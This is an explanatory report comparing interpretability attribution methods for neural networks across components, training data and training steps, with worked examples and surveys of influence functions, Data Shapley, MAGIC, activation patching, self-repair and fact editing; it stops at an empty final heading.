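# Why interpretability methods attribute behaviour separately to components, data and training, and what would unify them

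## Three questions about one trained model

Researchers in post-hoc interpretability try to explain the behaviour of trained models that were not designed to be readable. Much of this work is attribution, in which researchers pick a behaviour, such as a correct answer or a mistake, and score how much each of several factors contributed to it. They can ask which parts of the network produce the behaviour, which training examples it came from, or at which training steps the network acquired it. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, observe that post-hoc methods typically address one of these questions in isolation, so their explanations can miss how parts, examples and steps depend on each other.

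This report treats components, data and training trajectory as the three perspectives. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead count input features (the words of a prompt, the pixels of an image) as a perspective alongside data and components, and place methods that follow the path of training under data attribution. Researchers test their answers differently in each of the report's three perspectives. Those who study training data compare their scores with retrained models, those who study components switch off parts of a finished network, and those who study the training trajectory look for phases in a series of saved copies.

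### Parameters, steps and components

A neural network uses its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, to turn an input into an output. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. In a gradient step, the training program computes the gradient, a list of how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each parameter, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

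The optimiser is the rule that converts gradients into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient. AdamW, which Eichin and colleagues chose to analyse as typical of modern training, also uses a running average of earlier gradients, rescales the change to each parameter separately, and shrinks the parameters a little at every step. An example can therefore keep changing the parameters for some time after the step in which the network saw it. The training trajectory is the sequence of values the parameters take during training, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point along it.

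A component is a part of the network. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) describes a model as a graph of simple functions and treats each function with its own parameters as a component. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, typical components are the attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. The researcher decides how finely to divide the network. Shah and colleagues count 2,306 components in one small image classifier, where each convolutional filter is a component, and 82,944 in a vision transformer, where each row of a weight matrix is a component.

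### Two meanings of "contributed"

A factor's contribution to a behaviour can mean its counterfactual effect, which is how the behaviour changes when someone removes or alters the factor. To measure this for a component, researchers usually ablate it, meaning they remove or neutralise it, often by setting its parameters to zero, and run the model again. For a training example, they leave the example out and train a new model.

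The same statement can also describe a share in an additive decomposition, a set of scores that sum exactly to the quantity explained. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides the change in loss among parameters by multiplying the distance each parameter moved in a step by the slope of the loss along that parameter. With sufficiently fine integration, the products add up to the change in loss. In the paper's introductory example, two parameters move but the loss slopes along only one of them, so that one receives all the credit. Such a score describes what happened during training. It does not by itself show what would have happened if the parameter had stayed where it was, since the rest of training might then have gone differently.

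Epidemiologists have faced the same ambiguity for decades. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that some readers take this common statistic as the share of a disease caused by a risk factor, and others as the share that would disappear if the risk factor did. Fractions calculated for one factor at a time usually sum to more than 100%. If lowering either blood pressure or cholesterol would have prevented a heart attack, that heart attack counts in full toward both fractions. Levine adds that the preventive reading has little meaning unless the intervention is specified, because reducing obesity through diet would affect mortality differently from reducing it through liposuction.

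Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, make much the same demand of research on training data. On their definition, the influence of an example is the expected difference in a measured behaviour between a counterfactual model and the actual one, and it has no value until the researcher fixes three choices:

- the behaviour, for instance the loss on a test question or the raw score of one answer;
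- the intervention, for instance removing the example or giving it extra weight;
- the process that produces the counterfactual model, for instance full retraining or one further gradient step.

They tested these choices on a classifier of clothing images simple enough for the effects to be calculated exactly. Ranking the training examples by their effect on the loss gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the raw score. When they held the behaviour fixed and changed the process, the ranking from a single gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from fully re-optimising the model after a tiny change in an example's weight. Two methods can therefore disagree about an example without either being wrong.

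### A worked example

A model with two parameters can show the difference between the two meanings. The model is f(x) = a·b·x, with a = b = 0.5 at the start. The two training examples are A, with x = 1 and y = 1, and B, with x = 1 and y = 0. The loss is half the squared error, summed over both examples, and training is one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.5.

At x = 1 the untrained model outputs 0.25. This is 0.75 too low for example A and 0.25 too high for example B, so the errors sum to −0.5. The gradient for a is this sum multiplied by b, or −0.25, and the gradient for b is the same by symmetry. The step raises each parameter by 0.125, to 0.625, so the output at x = 1 rises by 0.1406, to 0.625 × 0.625 = 0.3906.

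For the components, setting a to zero reduces the output from 0.3906 to zero, and so does setting b to zero. The two ablation effects sum to 0.78, twice the output they are supposed to explain. Both measurements are correct, but it would be a mistake to read them as shares of the output.

The ablation effect also depends on what replaces the component. Shah and colleagues caution that ablation "is not removal", because a parameter set to zero is still part of the computation and puts the rest of the network in a condition that may never have occurred in training. Resetting a to its starting value of 0.5 instead lowers the output only to 0.3125, so the effect is 0.0781 rather than 0.3906. Zeroing measures how much the trained model's output depends on a, while resetting measures how much it depends on the change that training made to a.

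For the training data one has to repeat the training. There are four possible runs:

| Training data | a and b after the step | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6250 | 0.3906 |
| A only | 0.6875 | 0.4727 |
| B only | 0.4375 | 0.1914 |
| none | 0.5000 | 0.2500 |

Without A the output would have been 0.1914, so the effect of A is 0.3906 − 0.1914 = 0.1992. Without B it would have been 0.4727, so the effect of B is −0.0820. The signs are as expected, since A raises the output and B lowers it. But the two effects sum to 0.1172, which is less than the 0.1406 change to be explained.

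The result depends on the choice of counterfactual process even here. Instead of retraining without an example, we can train the finished model for one more step on that example alone. This raises the output by 0.2743 for A and lowers it by 0.1377 for B. A's effect is then about twice as large as B's, whereas under retraining it is almost two and a half times as large.

The trajectory raises the same problem once it has more than one step. A second step on both examples would bring the output to 0.4807. In an additive account, the first step contributed 0.1406 and the second 0.0901. But a run that skips either step is a one-step run, which ends at 0.3906. The counterfactual effect is therefore 0.0901 for both steps, and the first no longer has the larger share.

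### Interaction

The sums fail because of interaction, which is the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Relative to no training, A alone raises the output by 0.2227 and B alone lowers it by 0.0586, for a sum of 0.1641. A and B together raise it by 0.1406, so the interaction is −0.0234.

This number comes from the interaction between the two examples. Example A moves each parameter by 0.1875 and example B moves each by −0.0625, so the output after training is (0.5 + 0.1875 − 0.0625)². Expanding the square produces the term 2 × 0.1875 × (−0.0625) = −0.0234, which exists only when both examples are present. Leaving out either example removes this term, so the sum of the two removal effects counts it twice. That sum is therefore 0.1172, which is the full change of 0.1406 plus an extra −0.0234.

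For the components, the interaction accounts for the whole output. If both parameters are at zero, restoring only one of them leaves the output at zero, and restoring both gives 0.3906. The geneticist Richard Lewontin described this situation in his 1974 essay on heredity and environment, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006). He argued that if two men each lay bricks, one can count the bricks to see how much of the wall each built, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be absurd. The statistical method he criticised has an interaction term much like the one above, defined as whatever the sum of the separate deviations fails to account for. He also objected that the effect assigned to one cause depends on which values of the other are present. The example shows this on a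 small scale, since adding A raises the output by 0.2227 when B is absent and by 0.1992 when B is present.

An additive decomposition has to assign the interaction between A and B to one of them or divide it between them. Adding A to the training data before B gives A 0.2227 and B −0.0820. Adding B first gives A 0.1992 and B −0.0586. Both pairs sum to 0.1406, and the four training runs provide no basis for choosing between them. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the credit over all possible orders. This is a convention for dividing the interaction, and *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, states that it requires one training run for every possible subset of the data, a number that doubles with each added example. Another convention follows the parameters along the path that training actually took and assigns credit for each movement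 as it occurs.

Whichever convention one adopts, scores that sum to the right total are not necessarily reliable guides to intervention. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a strong version of this for input features in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result concerns methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. Linear means that in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, using such scores to infer how the output responds when a feature changes is in general no better than random guessing. A feature with a score of zero may still matter, and a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output. The theorem does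 not cover parameters or training examples, so it is at most a warning for them. Eichin and colleagues, whose scores for parameters, examples and steps also sum to the prediction, state that their framework is not designed to provide causal explanations.

Many practical methods aim at counterfactual effects but assume that these effects roughly add up. The methods in *Bergson* estimate the effect of leaving out one example and treat the effect of leaving out a group as roughly the sum of the individual effects. Shah and colleagues fit one score per component, so that sums of scores predict what happens when many components are ablated together. In the two-parameter model, this assumption is off by a sixth for the data and by a factor of two for the components. It can work better in large networks. Shah and colleagues concede that a sum is the wrong form for a highly non-linear network, but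 report high correlations between predicted and measured outputs in image classifiers. This may be partly because each component among thousands does little on its own. A few components could still interact strongly, even if predictions are good on average over random sets of components.

There is some direct evidence of such interactions. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to search for them by ablating input features, training examples or components. The search assumes that only a few interactions are strong and that each involves only a few factors. In an image classifier, they found groups of training images that were largely redundant, such as several dogs whose silhouettes all influenced the classification of one horse. They also found images from different classes that together fixed a boundary none of them could have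 fixed alone. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which introduced the more efficient version of the search, applies it to attention heads in a language model answering exam questions. According to Butler and colleagues, on high-school history questions the heads in early layers contributed mostly independently, while in later layers interactions mattered more, chiefly among heads in the same layer. Separate scores for each head would therefore describe that model's early layers better than its later ones.

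## Retraining experiments and what they show about training data

In leave-one-out retraining, researchers measure a training example's effect directly by training a new model without it. Statisticians applied the method to regression models long before anyone tried it on neural networks. It takes one new training run per example, so it is impractical for every example in a large dataset. Most data attribution methods are designed to predict the effect of removing one example, or a larger group, without training the extra models.

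Leave-one-out retraining can understate the influence of training examples that repeat each other. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and answers a certain question with the value of θ. Two identical training examples give the correct answer as 1, and no other example is relevant to the question. Training minimises half the squared error on each copy plus a penalty of 0.05θ², which pulls θ towards zero. The best value of θ is then 0.952 with both copies, 0.909 with one and zero with neither. Deleting either copy lowers the answer by only 0.043, because the other still pulls θ towards 1. Each example therefore gets a small leave-one-out score, even though deleting both would reduce the answer to zero.

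### Averaging over many datasets

Data Shapley (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applies the Shapley value to training data, so it adds each example to many datasets instead of removing it from one. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation. Let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on a subset S of the data. The contribution of example i to S is U(S with i) − U(S). The Shapley value averages this contribution over all subsets of a given size that lack i, and then averages over all sizes. In the example above, let U be the model's answer. Each copy contributes 0.909 when the other copy is absent and 0.043 when the other copy is present, so each receives a score of 0.476 and the two scores sum to 0.952.

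The appeal of this rule is that no other satisfies four conditions at once:

- an example that never changes the performance scores zero;
- two examples that always contribute equally score the same;
- if the performance measure is a sum of two measures, the scores are the sums of the scores for each;
- all the scores together add up to the performance of the model trained on the full dataset.

These are conditions for a fair division, and much of the work on Data Shapley concerns how to pay the owners of data.

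Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, are instead meant to predict the effect of deleting a particular group of training examples. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's response to one test example. A linear regression then predicts the response from ones and zeros showing which training examples were in the subset, and each training example's coefficient is its score. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them to zero, consistent with the finding that each test example depends on only a few training examples. For the two copies, fitting the regression to all four possible datasets, with a constant term and no penalty, again gives each a score of 0.476.

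The drawback is that an accurate datamodel takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, according to Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) in *TRAK*. They treat such a datamodel as an "oracle" against which to judge methods that need less computation.

### The influence function

The influence function replaces retraining with calculus. Koh and Liang brought it from robust statistics into deep learning in 2017. The starting point is a model whose parameters θ̂ minimise the total training loss L, the sum of the losses on all examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε·ℓ(z; θ), where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on z. The derivation has four steps:

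1. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy ∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H·dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L, which describes how the loss curves around θ̂.
3. Solving for the change in the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ̂).
4. For any measured behaviour f, such as the loss on a test example, the chain rule gives df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

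The influence of z on f is therefore minus the test gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. Deleting z means setting ε = −1, which reverses the sign. The formula is exact only for infinitely small changes in the weight of z, so it approximates the effect of a deletion.

For the two copies, the Hessian is 2.1 and the gradient of one copy is 0.952 − 1 = −0.048. The formula predicts that deleting a copy lowers the answer by 0.048/2.1 = 0.023, about half the true 0.043. The score is small because the two copies have already brought the answer close to its target, leaving little error to produce a gradient. According to Deng and colleagues, Hammoudeh and Lowd made the same criticism in a 2022 survey, arguing that influence functions rank training examples as unimportant when the model predicts them confidently.

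| Method | Score of each copy | Sum for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Data Shapley | 0.476 | 0.952 |
| Datamodel | 0.476 | 0.952 |

Deleting both copies lowers the answer by 0.952. The first two methods don't detect this effect because they evaluate each copy only with the other still in the dataset.

The derivation relies on three assumptions that neural networks tend to violate. Step 1 assumes that training has reached a minimum and that retraining would find the same minimum, slightly shifted. A neural network has many minima, and engineers often stop training before it reaches any of them. Step 3 assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, but in a large network the loss is flat in some directions, so the inverse does not exist. A common remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian,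 but the accuracy of the scores then depends on the constant. Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse by averaging over many nearby models. The third assumption is that the order of the data made no difference, because the formula uses only the final parameters.

Even where the assumptions hold, practical methods approximate the Hessian, because it has p² entries for a model with p parameters. EK-FAC, for example, treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's matrix using two much smaller ones.

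TRAK is a variant of the influence function that borrows an idea from datamodels. Park and colleagues first approximate the network near its final parameters by a function linear in those parameters. Training a classifier then becomes a logistic regression in which each example's input is its gradient, and statisticians have long had a good formula for deleting a point from a logistic regression. Since these gradients can have billions of entries, TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that shrinks them to thousands while roughly preserving their dot products. It then averages the calculation over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

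The random subsets are used partly to handle duplicates, presumably because some models are then trained on only one of two copies. In tests on image and text classifiers, TRAK predicted about as well as datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

### The linear datamodeling score

To compare such methods, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They drew 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each. For each test example, they averaged the five models' outputs to get one measured value per subset. They then predicted that value by summing the attribution method's scores for the training examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the measured and predicted values, which they averaged over 2,000 test examples.

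The LDS let researchers test attribution scores against retraining instead of judging by eye whether the highest-scoring examples looked relevant. But its predictions are sums of attribution scores, so it can't measure whether a method captures interactions. It also compares only ranks, so it ignores the size of the effects. All four methods in the table put the possible datasets in the right order, so a rank correlation would rate them equally, although the influence function predicts a joint effect of 0.045 instead of 0.952. In a larger dataset, understating the pair's effect could rank it wrongly against other examples, which would lower the LDS. Park and colleagues also chose the cut-off below which TRAK discards scores by maximising the LDS, so they tuned the method to the same measure they used to evaluate it.

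### Why the predictions failed in deep networks

By the early 2020s, researchers had good reason to doubt that influence functions predicted the results of leave-one-out retraining in deep networks. Deng and colleagues report that Basu, Pope and Feizi showed in 2021 that the estimates are sensitive to model size and training settings, and that influence computed on a single layer may not capture an example's overall influence.

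Bae and colleagues concluded in 2022 that influence functions in practice estimate the proximal Bregman response function, not the effect of retraining. Deng and colleagues describe this function as a version of leave-one-out that constrains the model's predictions. The new model's predictions have to stay close to the old model's, whereas a retrained model has no such constraint. Influence functions therefore measure something well defined, but it is different from the effect of retraining without a certain document.

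Randomness in training makes leave-one-out retraining an unreliable test of attribution methods. Models trained on the same data differ if they start from different parameters or see the data in a different order, and both usually depend on a random seed. Deleting one example from a large dataset typically changes the model less than changing the seed does. Deng and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models trained without one example were often indistinguishable from the original, even after averaging over several seeds. A low correlation between a method's scores and the retraining results may therefore reflect a bad method or a noisy experiment.

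In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue for the second reading, calling leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that the dataset determines, and think attribution should predict how changes to the dataset change that distribution. Averages can hide some of these effects. In a small regression task, deleting one training point shifted the average prediction the most. Deleting its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more with each other. The LDS compares averages, so it would have rated the neighbour as less important. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the researchers used influence functions to pick examples whose removal should make the outcome less dependent on the seed, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

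They also derived the influence function without assuming a single minimum. They started from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. At each step, the curvature of the loss modifies the effect accumulated so far, and the example's gradient adds to that effect if the example is in the current batch. They assumed that the learning rate shrinks suitably and that training settles in some local minimum. Under further conditions on how fast it settles and how the loss curves there, the accumulated effect converges to the influence function plus a remainder along the flat directions. On a regression task predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between unrolled differentiation and the influence function rose to about 90% late in training.

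This result helps explain why influence functions work as often as they do, and its conditions are much weaker than convexity. It still assumes that training has run long enough, which is doubtful for large language models. The influence function also leaves out the remainder, which in general depends on the path training took. The remainder barely affected the predictions in the tasks that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested, but those tasks used small networks and datasets.

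### Near-exact prediction for a single model

Another way to handle the noise is to fix the seed. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the error of any attribution method into two parts. One is the distance between the method's prediction and the average outcome over seeds, which a better method can reduce. The other is the variation between seeds, which no method can attribute to the data. Keeping the starting parameters and the order of the data the same in every run removes the second part. The researcher is then asking how this particular model would have behaved without the example, rather than how models trained this way would behave on average. These are two of the counterfactual processes that Li and colleagues insisted a researcher has to choose between.

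MAGIC computes the derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight through the whole training run, without using the inverse Hessian. This derivative is called a metagradient. The algorithm that computes it, REPLAY, works backwards from the last training step to the first. At each step it tracks how sensitive the final output is to the state of training, and uses this to calculate how much each example's weight affected the output through that step. An example's score is the sum of these effects over all steps. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which builds on this work, points out that one metagradient yields predictions for every possible subset of the data.

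Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. With 1% of the data removed from an image classifier, MAGIC reached an average LDS of 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. On the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close in absolute terms, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot.

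Part of the gap probably comes from the test's design. TRAK averages over several models to predict average behaviour, but here it was used to predict the behaviour of a model trained with one particular seed. The TRAK paper tested the method on subsets half the size of the training set, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. The high scores still show that the effect of deleting a small amount of training data is predictable in a deep network, which the earlier failures had put in doubt.

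Retraining experiments also show where adding up separate effects stops working. The LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. They attribute this to curvature, because the metagradient describes how the output responds near the full dataset and large deletions move away from it. The method computes its derivative exactly, so the loss of accuracy comes from adding up the effects. Deng and colleagues note that the additivity assumption lacks a theoretical justification for many popular methods, including influence functions and Data Shapley, even though selecting the highest-scoring examples as training data relies on it.

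MAGIC needs a separate metagradient for each test example, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so it is better suited to explaining one answer than thousands. It also needs the training procedure to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard procedures are not smooth and need adjusting. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then cannot measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

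### The present state for large language models

Nobody can run these checks on the largest models. Researchers have applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, where even one retraining run for a test is infeasible. MAGIC's results on language models come from fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining. Several faster versions of the influence function have passed only a weaker test, which compares their scores with those of the full formula on small models. Agreement shows that the faster version reproduces the formula, but the formula itself may be wrong about the effects of retraining. Deng and colleagues conclude that, after the modifications made for speed, it is unclear whether the scores still approximate leave-one-out retraining or track a different quantity.

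Tests of usefulness also give mixed results. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, tests methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to the documents they came from. No method was best at all three, and simple baselines that do no attribution were sometimes good enough. One reason to expect this for tracing facts is that ordinary text search finds documents that state a fact, while attribution looks for documents whose removal would change the model's answer. Removing a document that states the fact may not change the answer, particularly if many other documents state it too.

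### What a perfect score would omit

Even a method that predicted the result of every deletion exactly, for a fixed seed and for groups of any size, would not show when an example had its effect. Zhang and colleagues identify a related limitation: leave-one-out and influence functions give duplicates identical scores, though one copy may have come early in training and the other late. Methods that follow the path of training, such as TracIn, can distinguish the two copies. Deng and colleagues describe a version of leave-one-out that removes an example from one chosen point in a particular run, because the same example can have a very different effect at different stages. MAGIC calculates a contribution for every step, but its final score is the sum of these contributions.

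Even a perfect score would not show where in the network a training example had its effect, because retraining experiments compare models by their outputs. Two examples can lower the loss on a test question by the same amount, and so receive the same score, when one changes an attention head that copies names and the other changes an MLP layer that stores a fact. Restricting an influence function to the parameters of one component partly solves this, but it requires knowing which component to choose, and deleting training data does not reveal that.

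## Interventions on a trained network and what they show about its components

To locate a behaviour inside a network, researchers intervene on parts of a single trained model while it processes an input. Each trial requires running the network once rather than training it again, and the result does not vary with a random seed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that this setting is unusually good for causal research, because researchers can read every internal value and repeat interventions quickly. But the individual parameters have no obvious meaning, and it is unclear how to group them into units worth testing.

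### Ablation and activation patching

A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs for a particular input. Zero ablation replaces these numbers with zeros, mean ablation with their average over many inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on an unrelated input.

The choice can reverse the result. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated a head in the last attention layer of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The head added to the score of the correct next word, yet setting its output to zero sometimes raised that score. The cause was the final normalisation step, which divides the sum of all the components' outputs by a measure of that sum's size. Removing one output can shrink the divisor, which amplifies the remaining outputs.

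In activation patching, the researcher takes the replacement from a matched prompt, using three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network processes the original prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the network processes an altered prompt that no longer leads to the right answer.
3. In the restored run, the network processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved clean value and lets the later layers compute from there.

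One version is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate facts in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands. In the clean run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The tracing effect of an activation is the increase in the probability of "Seattle" when that activation is restored to its clean value in the corrupted run. In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers at once.

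Researchers can also do the reverse and insert one corrupted activation into the clean run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) write in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this is now the usual way to measure a component's importance.

### Attribution patching

Patching each component takes a separate run, which is slow for a large network. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a component's activation is a in the clean run and a′ in the corrupted run, and Y is the measured output, then replacing a with a′ changes Y by roughly (a′ − a)·∂Y/∂a.

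Like the influence function, this replaces an intervention with a slope, and it fails where the slope poorly predicts the intervention's effect. Suppose the output equals some internal sum s but is capped at 1, and one head supplies all of s = 2. A small change in the head has no effect on the output, so its score is zero, even though removing the head would take the output from 1 to 0.

### Why testing one component at a time fails

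Even exact patching can give misleading results when components depend on each other. Suppose the output is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and only two components affect it. The table shows how much the output changes under each test.

| How the two components combine | Corrupt one in the clean run | Restore one in the corrupted run | Corrupt both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (one backs up the other) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
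| In series (one feeds the other) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The output requires both at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When one component backs up another, corrupting either alone has no effect, so a researcher who relied on this test would discard both. When two components act in series, each gets full credit and the credits sum to 2. When the output requires both components, as with the two multiplied parameters earlier, each gets full credit if we test by corrupting it and none if we test by restoring it alone.

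Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two single-component tests differ by an interaction term. The effect of corrupting a component equals the effect of restoring it, plus

Y(clean) − Y(component restored) − Y(component corrupted) + Y(corrupted).

The term measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is −1 for the backup pair, 0 for the series and +1 for the pair that must work together. Its size is limited by how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the rest of the network, and the curvature of the function that the later layers compute. The term therefore stays small when the two prompts are close.

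How closely the two tests agree depends heavily on the choice of prompts. In GPT-2 small, an early language model often used to test these methods, they ranked attention heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On a name-completion task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined a benchmark of 129 small transformers that researchers compiled from known programs, so the correct answer is known. In 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component, so a method that does well on this benchmark may still fail on a trained network.

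### COAR

Shah and colleagues ablate many components at once rather than one at a time. Their method, COAR, zeroes a random 5% or 10% of a network's components and records the model's output on a test example. For their image classifiers, this output is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. They repeat the ablation with 50,000 random subsets for their smallest network and 200,000 for the largest. A linear regression on the results then gives each component a score, as datamodels do for training examples.

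COAR's scores were judged by how well their sums predicted the effect of new random ablations. When 5% of the components of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were ablated, COAR's predictions correlated at 0.65 with the measured outputs. Summing the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of only 0.34. Those single effects were measured exactly, so the shortfall comes entirely from how the effects combine.

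COAR can still miss a backup component. In the first row of the table, suppose each component is ablated in 5% of the trials. Ablating one matters only if the other is also ablated, so the regression gives each a score of about 0.05, although ablating both lowers the output by 1. A linear score averages over the random ablations, and in most of them the other component is still present.

The scores are still good enough to guide changes to a model. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters. Zeroing those eight cut the network's accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving its overall accuracy.

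### Self-repair

Backups occur in real networks. The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". Ablating all three name movers reduced the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads made up most of the difference, roughly tripling their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and these backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

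McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters when they ablated whole attention layers. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some later attention layers contributed more to the leading answer, while some MLP layers that had been lowering its score lowered it less. Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. They found such repair in many later layers of several models, but it varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from the normalisation step alone. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain the repair.

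Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablation are already responding to the ablated component in the intact model, rather than switching on afterwards. They tested this on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried about half of the verdict. They set the core to graded values λ, where 1 is its normal activation, −1 is its activation for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If a component switched on, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line, own + γλ, where own is the component's contribution at λ = 0 and γ is its fixed slope. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 the slope was negative,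 meaning that they contributed more as the core's signal weakened.

On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation are the same intervention applied at uncontrolled strengths, which could explain some of the noise that earlier researchers saw. But the evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task and from components chosen for their link to words about truth. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fit the line. This evidence is too narrow to overturn what Rushing and Nanda found on general text. On both accounts, the measured effect of ablating a head combines what the head did with how the others responded.

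### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues designed ROME on the assumption that finding where a model holds a fact should show where to change it. ROME replaces a fact by making a small, calculated change to the weights of one MLP layer, which they chose using causal tracing results averaged over many facts.

Hase and colleagues tested the idea on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a range of layers, then used ROME at each of these layers to insert a false answer. They measured edit success as the rise in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success,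 and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects failures at the last layer. However, the finding does not rest on ROME alone, because Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to editing success when they trained the model to give the true answer despite a noised subject, which is the task most like causal tracing.

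*Does Localization Inform Editing?* still credits causal tracing with helping to show that MLP layers act on a fact at the last word of the subject's name, and ROME does work better there than at other words. The paper suggests that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute, but does not test this. It limits its conclusions to short English prompts and the two models studied.

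Tracing shows that an activation carries enough information to restore the answer in a damaged run, but it does not show that the located component stores the fact. The information may have come from the weights of earlier layers, and changing the weights at the located layer may be neither necessary nor the best way to change the answer. The edits by Shah and colleagues do better, perhaps because they used ablation both to compute the scores and to make the edit.

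### Circuit methods in 2026

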